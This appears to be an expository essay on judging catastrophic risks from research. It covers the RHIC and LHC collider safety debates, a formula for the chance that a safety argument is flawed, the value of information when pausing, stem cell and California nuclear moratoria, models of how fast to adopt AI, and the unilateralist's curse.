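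Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had noticed another gap. A cosmic ray hits the Moon from one side, so whatever it produces tends to fly onward at great speed. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest. Every strangelet made on the Moon might therefore have broken up even if those made at RHIC would survive. To close the gap, they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Since a typical galaxy has only about five supernovae in a thousand years, they calculated that the risk per collision is below 10⁻¹⁹, which limits RHIC's total risk to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

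This bound also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest in a laboratory wall and start growing, yet decay in space millions of years before a star formed around it. They thought this highly contrived. Playing devil's advocate, Kent (2000) collected more such possibilities in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He argued that every bound depends on assumptions about how strangelets form and survive, as well as on data. A bound of 1 in 50 million can therefore be trusted only if the chance that its assumptions are wrong is about that small.

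### How small a risk is small enough

In the first version of their review, in 1999, the Brookhaven physicists gave lunar bounds ten times weaker than those in the table. They said that even the weakest, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound works out to 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it allowed for a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth during that time.

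Kent's plausible guess is that the Brookhaven review mistook strong evidence against near-certain disaster for strong evidence against much smaller risks. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then even on the most cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would have had almost no chance of surviving. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's whole history, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

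Kent's main objection concerns the expected loss. Multiplying a chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ by the 6 billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound in the revised review, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have authorized RHIC if the experiment were certain to kill 120 people. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as the equivalent certain loss, so he thought a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ should be no more acceptable. Álvaro de Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

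De Rújula's objection would hold if Kent had predicted 120 deaths, but Kent stressed that his figures were bounds and that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He argued that when physicists offer a bound as sufficient reassurance, the public should ask whether it would accept a risk that large. This seems right, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous, and Kent did not examine whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient without the bounds.

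He also proposed a limit on acceptable risk. British radiation authorities wanted the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk until the chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people was below one in a million per year. An accident that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so by the same standard its probability should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count equally, and humanity could otherwise last a billion years, the limit falls to about 10⁻²².

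Critics replied that this ignores the benefits of research, including the small chance that a discovery will one day save many lives. Kent partly agreed, but noted that benefits could justify a risk, not make it negligible. Others suggested that an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to end humanity, which would allow a risk of about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent thought natural dangers were a poor excuse for adding avoidable ones, just as an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

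His figure of 120 deaths is more persuasive than his limit of 10⁻¹⁵, which he gets by applying a rule about nuclear waste to an activity with quite different benefits. But the limit can be met, since the cosmic-ray bound on a collapse of the vacuum is about twenty orders of magnitude lower.

The Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their reassurance about the bounds after Kent criticized it. Their revised review dropped the phrase "comfortable margin" and explicitly declined to decide what level of risk would be acceptable. They still saw "no reason to delay" RHIC, because they thought theory ruled out the danger. Kent considered the revision scientifically adequate. But as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorization or publicized the change, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the original version. He cited the physicist Francesco Calogero's warning that such reassurances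 eventually damage all scientists' credibility on risk and make public debate less rational.

### The Large Hadron Collider and the lawsuits

The next big machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva. Dar and colleagues had already calculated that their supernova argument gave a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's heavy-ion experiment. That would weaken a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1 in 1,000. They advised physicists to look for better arguments.

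By the time the LHC was ready in 2008, however, the public was mostly worried about black holes. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Johnson (2017) traces how the case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two groups of theorists showed that the LHC might do so if space has extra dimensions. CERN answered in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which theorists had predicted but nobody had observed. The next year William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned whether black holes really evaporate, although he later called the effect "almost certainly right".

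CERN then commissioned a safety case that did not depend on evaporation. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published it in 2008, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe it as a series of backups:

- Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay quickly.
- If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes for billions of years, and these would have stopped inside the Earth, which is still here.
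- If they were both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the LHC might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, would trap even the fast ones. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would consume such a star much sooner, and astronomers observe white dwarfs and neutron stars far too old for that to have happened.

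In some versions of the theory, black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed parts of their argument. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points, but Johnson found no reply to his criticism of their assumptions about the size of the black holes.

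Johnson suspects that CERN wanted a particular answer and changed its reasons whenever one failed. All five members of its safety group came from its theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later told a magazine that the reviews had been a "foregone conclusion". But honest reviewers would also replace a doubtful argument with a better one, and the argument from dense stars was better because it did not depend on Hawking radiation.

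CERN also avoided the kind of numbers that had caused trouble at Brookhaven. Its chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* that officials were to say the probability was zero, not that it was very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees gave the risk as no more than 1 in 50 million, which equals the RHIC bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, Ellis contacted him. By Ellis's account, Rees said he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

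Opponents of the LHC went to court in several countries. None of them won a halt, and Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, explains that the early rulings did not turn on the physics:

| Where | What the plaintiffs wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2008 | An order against CERN | Dismissed, because a treaty makes CERN immune from lawsuits there |
| Germany | An order that the government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation | Unsuccessful; the plaintiffs had appealed to the Constitutional Court by early 2009 |
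| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | Emergency measures to stop the start-up | Refused in a brief email that gave no reasons |
| Hawaii, 2008 | A US environmental review and a halt until it was complete | Dismissed, because the US government's part in the LHC was too small for the law to apply |

The plaintiffs in the Hawaiian suit came closest to asking for a research moratorium, since a win would have stopped work only until the government finished an environmental review. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that the plaintiffs pursue it through politics.

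### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Compton's three in a million, the bounds for RHIC and CERN's "zero" all depended on somebody's reasoning being correct. Ord and colleagues showed how to include the chance that it is not. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of catastrophe has two parts:

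P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), which is one in a billion. In their example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening:

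P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Bethe's answer to Kent addressed P(X|A), the chance of ignition if the physicists had understood the physics, but not the chance that they had misunderstood it.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a biomedical study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but the supernova argument for RHIC's safety had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

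Weapons physicists made a serious mistake of this kind in 1954. Los Alamos designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

The RHIC safety case also had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such disasters were common, the survivors would look back on an unbroken record of safety, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. They corrected for this by using estimates of when planets form, and still concluded that the risk from accelerators was very low, below 10⁻¹² a year.

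A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the risk from flawed reasoning would then fall from one in a million to one in a billion. The successive arguments of Giddings and Mangano work this way. But flaws are often related. Kent noted that the cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC used some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments, so a surprise about strange matter could undermine both.

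A bigger difficulty is that P(X|not-A) is itself a guess. This table keeps the rest of the example fixed and changes only that number.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

With the lowest guess for P(X|not-A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety case is flawed, the correction disappears. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody really knows what value to use, but they argue that the laboratory has to justify a low one. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the LHC, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not-A) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

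There is at least a partial argument for a lower figure. A mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly, and there would also have to be some explanation for why old white dwarfs still exist. Most mistakes in the safety case would remove only one of these obstacles. Completely unexpected physics could remove several at once, though, and the probability of that is the hardest to estimate.

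Some readers worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues replied that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall risk in their example would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

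The formula is therefore better at showing when a very low estimate deserves little trust than at supplying a replacement. In practice, this means such estimates need independent checks. Kent recommends having one team assess an experiment's safety and another look for flaws in the assessment, as do Ord and colleagues.

### Why nobody ordered a pause

In the United States, the law largely leaves federal agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that the government is immune from most lawsuits unless Congress has permitted them. The main law that permits them covers money damages after an injury, but it does not let a court stop an experiment in advance, and it exempts decisions that are within an agency's discretion. Johnson contrasts this with the regulation of private companies, where a one-in-a-million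 chance of killing one person is often enough to trigger action. Brookhaven started RHIC after its reviewers had calculated an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reviewers believed that the real risk was essentially zero.

Courts can stop dangerous work, but they rarely do so when the harm may never happen. In 1946, however, an American appeals court ruled against a Kentucky coal company whose mining might have caused a landslide onto a railroad. The court accepted that a disaster was unlikely but said that a court "will not gamble with human life". Similar numbers of experts had testified on each side. A judge in a collider case would struggle to find qualified witnesses with no stake in the outcome, because about half the world's particle physicists use CERN.

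The laboratories had little reason to stop on their own, because particle physicists mostly agreed that theory had already settled the matter. Kent thought more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds for RHIC considerably. The physicists in charge did not think they needed that evidence, and getting it would have delayed an expensive machine. An electrical fault in September 2008 did stop the LHC for more than a year, but CERN needed the time for repairs, and nobody had made the restart depend on further safety work.

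### What years of safe operation prove

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009, and neither has destroyed the Earth. Shortly before the LHC's planned start, Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working, because within weeks everyone would know that the safety group had been right. Johnson objects that switching it on could not prove this. In some of the scenarios that Giddings and Mangano analyzed, a black hole would remain unnoticed inside the Earth and take 300,000 years to become dangerous.

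Safe operation is evidence against a high estimate of the risk, such as a one-half chance of destruction in the first year, but Kent and Ord and colleagues never said that a disaster was likely. If the LHC had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, it would still have a 99.9999 percent chance of running safely for those ten years. Someone who put the risk at zero would expect almost the same record, so the record hardly helps to decide between the two estimates. By the reasoning that applied to trouble-free laboratory runs, even 25 safe years would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 8 per year on the risk, and Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors makes the evidence weaker still.

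The better evidence for safety comes from old stars, improved theory and the experiments' own results. Physicists at the LHC have searched their data for signs of microscopic black holes and found none. That makes the black hole scenario less likely, but it does not justify the claim that a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left a comfortable margin.

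## Why disagreement can make waiting worthwhile

The physicists at Brookhaven could have delayed starting their collider while theorists looked for tighter bounds on the danger from strange matter. Such a delay makes sense only if the findings could change what the laboratory does, such as whether it switches the machine on.

When experts disagree about a risk, there is often something to learn by gathering evidence before deciding. The value of information is how much that evidence improves the decision on average. In the 1970s, economists showed that the chance to learn more can justify postponing a project that looks worthwhile on average. Their argument relies on irreversibility, meaning that the choice can't be undone once better evidence arrives.

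### Choices that nobody can undo

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a tract of wild land that a developer might build on. Planners don't yet know how much people will value the wilderness, but they will know more later. If they leave the land alone, they can still develop it in ten years, but if they develop it and then discover that the wilderness was worth more, they cannot restore it. Leaving the land wild therefore has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses, so it may be best to postpone a project even when its average return is positive. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

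Economists now call the extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not come from a dislike of risk, so planners who care only about average results should count it too. It is closely related to the value of information, but *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the two are not identical.

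The original result applies when the choice is all-or-nothing or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. When planners can choose how much to develop and the benefits are not proportional, the prospect of learning more does not always favor a smaller first step. The OECD also points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible. For example, closing a laboratory can delay a treatment until after some patients who needed it have died.

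Some research, like building on wild land, has effects that can't be undone. Nobody can recall instructions for making a dangerous virus once a journal has published them, or recapture an organism that has spread. The case for waiting is weaker when research is easy to stop halfway.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder is considering a research program with a benefit of 100, in whatever units people use to compare money, knowledge and lives. The program might also cause a catastrophe that costs 10,000. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the program is worth, on average:

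100 − 10,000p

This equals zero when p, the probability of harm, is 1 percent. At this break-even risk, the expected loss equals the benefit of going ahead. The funder should approve the program if the risk is lower and reject it if the risk is higher.

Experts fall into two camps. One camp puts the risk at 0.1 percent, which makes the program worth 100 − 10 = 90. The other puts it at 5 percent, which makes the program worth 100 − 500 = −400, so the funder would do better to reject it and get 0. The funder cannot tell who is right, but gives the first camp a nine-tenths chance. If it goes ahead now, the average result is:

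0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−400) = 81 − 40 = 41

Since 41 is more than 0, the funder should approve the program if it has to decide today. But suppose it could first find out which camp is right. It would then go ahead if the first camp is right and cancel if the second is:

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

The information is worth 81 − 41 = 40. All of the gain comes from the one case in ten where the funder cancels a program it would otherwise have approved.

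A pause also has a cost, and it may fail to settle the matter. Let the cost be 10, let q be the chance that the pause reveals which camp is right, and assume that the funder goes ahead if it learns nothing. The pause is then worth:

81q + 41(1 − q) − 10 = 31 + 40q

This is more than 41 when q is above 25 percent. The funder should therefore pause if the chance of settling the dispute is above one in four, even though it thinks the program is probably safe.

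The average of the two estimates, using the same weights, is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If all the experts agreed on a risk of 0.59%, and no study was likely to change their minds, going ahead would still be worth 41. A pause would gain nothing and would reduce that to 31. The average risk is the same in both cases, but the funder has a reason to wait only when the experts disagree.

The reason to wait is that the question is open and someone could answer it. Experts might all agree that there is a 90 percent chance the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance it is 5 percent, and a pause would be worth just as much as if they disagreed. Disagreement suggests that existing evidence has not settled a question, but it does not show that new evidence could. No study of radiation, for example, would have ended the dispute between Pauling and Teller.

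### When disagreement gives no reason to wait

Whether the break-even risk of 1 percent falls between the two camps' estimates matters much more than how far apart the estimates are. In each row of this table, the second camp's estimate is fifty times the first's, as in the example, and the funder still gives the first camp a weight of nine-tenths.

| First camp's estimate | Second camp's estimate | If the first camp is right | If the second camp is right | Value of finding out |
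|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | Go ahead | Go ahead | 0 |
| 0.1% | 5% | Go ahead | Stop | 40 |
| 1.5% | 75% | Stop | Stop | 0 |

In the first row, the experts' disagreement is no reason to delay the work, even if it lasts for years. In the last row, the funder should reject the program and not call the rejection a pause for evidence about which camp is right, because the work wouldn't restart either way. The work might still restart if engineers found a way to make it safer.

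The break-even risk depends on the stakes. If the harm from the catastrophe were 10 million instead of 10,000, the break-even risk would fall to 0.001 percent, and both original camps' estimates would be far above it. So a dispute over tiny probabilities can matter when the harm is the end of the world, and people who disagree about a program's benefits may draw opposite conclusions from the same risk estimate.

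The funder's answer also depends on how much weight it gives the more worried camp:

| Weight on the 5% camp | Value of going ahead now | Best choice without more evidence | Value of finding out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | Go ahead | 4 |
| 10% | 41 | Go ahead | 40 |
| 20% | −8 | Stop | 72 |
| 50% | −155 | Stop | 45 |
| 90% | −351 | Stop | 9 |

Evidence is most valuable when the decision is close. With a weight of 1 percent, a pause that costs 10 cannot be worthwhile, however good the study. Above about 18 percent, the funder should not proceed without more evidence, and a study is valuable because it might justify going ahead with the program.

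There is no agreed way to choose how much weight to give the higher risk estimate. Counting experts is unreliable when they all trained in the same field and rely on the same data. One reason not to set the weight at zero is that the reassuring argument may contain a mistake, a possibility Ord and colleagues included in their formula for collider risks. Someone who is certain that the risk is 0.1 percent will see any pause as a loss of 10, so the argument for waiting is meant for people who are unsure which experts to believe.

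The example also assumes conclusive evidence. Suppose instead that a study identifies the right camp 80 percent of the time. There is an 8 percent chance that the program is dangerous and the study leads the funder to cancel it, which saves 0.08 × 400 = 32. There is also an 18 percent chance that the program is acceptable and the study leads the funder to cancel it, which loses 0.18 × 90 = 16. The study is worth about 16, less than half as much as a conclusive one. A study that was right only 70 percent of the time would be worth less than 4, and the funder should not pause for it.

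### The cost of delay: stem cells after 2001

The harm done by a delay is hard to measure because nobody sees the discoveries that scientists would have made. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) is one of the better attempts. It examines limits on American funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any cell type in the body. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated these cells from human embryos in 1998.

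In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. His policy was based on a moral objection to destroying embryos, so no experiment could have met a condition for ending it. It still shows how government restrictions affect a fast-moving field.

Private companies, charities and states could still pay for any stem cell research. But scientists who used this money to study new cell lines and federal money to study the old ones had to run physically separate laboratories. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the old lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

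Furman and colleagues counted how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. This kind of research was spreading to other countries anyway, so comparing American output before and after 2001 would not have been enough to show the policy's effect. They therefore did the same count for early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. RNA interference was also an American breakthrough of 1998, and biologists considered it about equally important, but the new policy did not apply to it. If American scientists lost ground in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

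Furman and colleagues estimated that American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 percent short of its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American scientists made up much of it from 2004 to 2007. If the shortfall lasted for exactly those first three years, it amounted to a little over one year's worth of work. Scientists at leading universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other money. Those who worked with foreign colleagues also lost less.

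The world probably lost less than the United States did, because laboratories elsewhere carried on and some countries built up their own programs. In other ways the estimate may be too low, because citations to early papers do not measure harm to patients or the loss of new lines of research that nobody started. A complete stop would also have left scientists without the private money that helped them recover.

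A short interruption to basic research may therefore reduce its benefit modestly, as the example assumes. Delaying a benefit of 100 by two years reduces its present value by about 9 if people discount the future at 5 percent a year. The loss would be much larger for a nearly finished vaccine during an epidemic.

### Evidence that does not arrive: nuclear power in California

People who propose a pause can easily overestimate the chance that it will settle anything. California's moratorium on new nuclear power plants, in place since 1976, covers construction rather than research, but it is an unusually clear example of a moratorium whose end depends on evidence.

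The state law, set out in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), bars the California Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear fission plant until the commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level radioactive waste. No disposal site has to be open by then. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it within 100 legislative days. The law exempts the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre reactors, which utilities were already planning or building.

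Two utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. California replied that its concern was economic, because without a way to dispose of spent fuel, storage pools would fill up and reactors might become very expensive or have to close. The Supreme Court accepted that explanation and upheld the moratorium in 1983 (opinion available from FindLaw). California's stated reason was close to the economists' argument, since a nuclear plant is a huge commitment and legislators wanted to know more about its costs first. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had faced a similar request in 1977 but declined to stop licensing reactors because it thought work on disposal was making enough progress.

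That progress did not lead to a disposal site. Federal law required the government to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose to bury it at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, describes years of technical and legal challenges, management problems, licensing delays and rising costs. The Energy Commission has never made the finding that would end the moratorium. As of June 2026, the country had no disposal site for high-level waste, according to *SB 925* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy.

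The moratorium is still in force after fifty years, but legislators have begun to reconsider it. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) covers a February bill that would have let the state approve newer reactor types. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that by May its supporters had scaled it back to a study. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on September 30. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), gives the Energy Commission until January 1, 2028 to assess new nuclear plants and recommend changes to the 1976 law.

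The moratorium even made it harder to learn what the state was giving up by keeping it. Lisa Calderon, the bill's author, said that state agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 plans for clean electricity because the law prevented anyone from building it. The new law explicitly allows agencies to study nuclear power while the moratorium lasts.

Opponents of the bill answered that nobody can calculate the full cost of a reactor until the government settles what to do with the reactor's waste. They have a point, because the problem that worried legislators in 1976 remains unsolved. The long wait therefore does not prove that the moratorium was a mistake. But California made its decision depend on a step that only the federal government could take, and set no date to review the moratorium.

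In the worked example, the funder goes ahead if the pause is inconclusive. Under an open-ended rule like California's, the prohibition would stay in place instead, which is worth 0. If q is the chance of settling the matter, the pause is then worth 81q − 10. This exceeds the 41 from going ahead immediately only if q is above 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for a pause with a fixed end. An open-ended pause makes more sense if the funder would reject the program on present evidence anyway, as it should when it gives the worried camp a weight of 20 percent.

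A funder can also repeat the test each year. If another year of waiting costs 4, it is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer during that year is at least 10 percent, since a tenth of 40 is 4. The time already spent matters only as a sign that the chance may be lower than people first thought. Somebody also has to do the work that would produce the answer. In response to proposals to slow AI, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has asked what people would do with the extra time.

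### When the evidence comes from the research itself

Sometimes scientists can learn how dangerous a line of research is only by doing it. A complete moratorium then prevents them from gathering the evidence they need to decide whether to resume. Economists call this kind of learning "learning by doing", and they disagree about how much it weakens the case for delay.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology, such as generative AI. The technology raises productivity but might be harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. In the model, adoption should be gradual because industries that have not yet switched are easier to protect if the technology proves harmful. It should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with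 the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. Unregulated companies adopt too fast when other people bear some of the damage. Quartz reports that the two economists tentatively favored a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular industries.

Their main model assumes that evidence accumulates over time, whether or not companies use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) changes that assumption. If regulators learn about harms from real use, delay postpones both the benefits and the evidence, and the best policy is generally to adopt faster. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption in schools and lost jobs as examples of harms that are hard to assess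 in a laboratory, and says this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, and which one applies depends on the kind of harm. Gans's examples are harms that show up early, in many small instances, and that people can partly repair. For a rare catastrophe, a safe run is only weak evidence of safety, as it was for the colliders. If the funder in the worked example ran the whole program once and nothing went wrong, the weight it gives the second camp should fall only from 10 percent to about 9.6 percent. A trial with a hundredth of the risk would lower it to 9.996 percent. Learning by doing helps with such a danger only if researchers can measure something short of the catastrophe, such as whether an altered microbe survives outside the laboratory.

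When small steps can reveal harms while the damage is still limited, they are better than either stopping or starting at full scale. Gans recommends something similar in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. He accepts that the effects of AI may be hard to reverse, but prefers small experiments to a pause for the same reason.

Even when the evidence comes from a separate study, researchers may not need to stop while they wait for it. Suppose the program in the example lasts ten years, with its benefit and risk spread evenly, and a study will show after one year which camp is right. If the laboratory works through that year, it gains 10 and faces an average expected loss of 5.9, for a net gain of 4.1. It then continues only if the first camp is right, which adds 0.9 × 81 = 72.9, for a total of 77. Pausing until the study is finished is worth 81, before subtracting any loss from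 the delay. The pause therefore gains only 4, not 40, because the laboratory can quit before it has taken most of the risk. The pause would gain the full 40 if all the risk came from the first experiment, or if that experiment's results were enough for someone else to continue the work.

Disagreement also makes penalties a less reliable substitute for a pause. In principle, a government could charge developers for any harm they cause and let them decide whether to proceed. But a developer who believes the risk is 0.1 percent expects to pay only 10 for a catastrophe that costs 10,000, and will go ahead even if the true risk is 5 percent. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) found that such taxes fail when people hold different beliefs about the danger and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first choose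 between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then, after a trial, decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

### Where the precautionary principle differs

People often defend moratoria by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The economists' argument is compatible with this, because a funder may have good reason to pause even if it gives the worried scientists only a one-in-ten chance of being right.

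Under stronger versions of the principle, an activity that might cause serious harm must wait until its supporters have shown that it is safe. This departs from the economists' reasoning when both camps' estimates are below the break-even risk. If the estimates are 0.01 and 0.5 percent, the economists' reasoning favors going ahead because the program is worthwhile whichever camp is right, but under the strong principle the funder must stop because neither camp has shown that the program is safe. The strong principle also takes no account of how much the work would achieve or whether anyone could ever supply the proof, so a moratorium based on it may never end.

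The main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it rules out every option, including caution, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Stopping research on a virus might leave the world without a vaccine when an epidemic arrives. That harm would also be serious and irreversible, and nobody can prove that it will not happen. The principle seems clear only because the people who apply it consider the dangers of acting and ignore those of holding back.

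Some defenders accept this and limit the principle to special cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. This is a serious reply, because a funder might have no basis for a number like the nine-tenths weight in the worked example. Rather than invent one, it could judge the program by the worst realistic estimate, which values it at −400, and stop. But somebody would still have to decide which estimates are realistic. If the funder rejected the 5 percent estimate as unrealistic, the worst remaining estimate would be 0.1 percent, and the funder would go ahead under the same rule.

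## Who asks for a moratorium, and why they ask everyone to stop

The funder in the worked example could pause the program on its own, but few fields have a single party that can stop the work. Laboratories in a dozen countries may be able to run the same experiment, each with its own money and its own reading of the evidence, so scientists who want a pause usually ask the whole field for one. If each laboratory decides for itself, the work may go ahead because one of them underestimates the danger or because nobody wants to be the only one to stop.

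### One wrong judgment out of ten

Suppose ten groups could each do an experiment that is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Each group studies the question honestly and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the experiment safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. There is therefore about a 65 percent chance that at least one group goes ahead, which is enough to cause the harm.

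Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. If each of N groups has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 10 percent, the chance rises to 88 percent for twenty groups and above 99 percent for fifty.

In the model, everyone wants the common good, and people are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. But the most hopeful person's estimate decides what happens, even when the average estimate is sensible. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many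 other settlers could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Groups can reduce the danger by sharing their evidence, or by requiring more than a slightly favorable estimate before they act. In one version of the model, someone who alone can act should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and if four can, for an estimate above the full size of a typical error. Groups can also decide together. If the ten groups voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly judge the experiment safe is about 1 in 7,000. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA as a case in which scientists held back until they could decide jointly.

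These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would all be right or all be wrong, so the chance of a bad experiment would stay at 10 percent even if they voted. Real laboratories' mistakes are partly independent, because the laboratories share data and training but differ in temperament and in what they stand to gain.

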